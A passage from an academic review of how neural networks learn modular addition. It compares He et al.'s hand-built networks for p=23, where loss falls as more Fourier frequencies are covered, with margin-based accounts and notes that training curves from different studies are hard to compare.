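He et al. showed that the accounts' objectives agree early in training, while the scores are small. For the end of training, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan calculated the Fourier fraction at the maximum margin. He et al. also tested how useful covering every frequency is by building networks by hand for p=23, with 128 neurons and a fixed weight scale. The average loss fell from 1.64 with one frequency to 0.03 with four, and to 7×10⁻¹⁵ with all eleven. This supports the margin account's claim that covering every frequency uses the weights efficiently, but because the networks were not trained, it does not show that training covers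 every frequency for that reason.

The measurements made during training are harder to compare. Morwani and colleagues plotted the normalized margin, while He and colleagues tracked the loss, accuracy, phase alignment, concentration of frequencies and weight norm. They also used different training methods and penalties, so we can't tell from these curves whether the waves in a given network formed before its normalized margin rose or at the same time.
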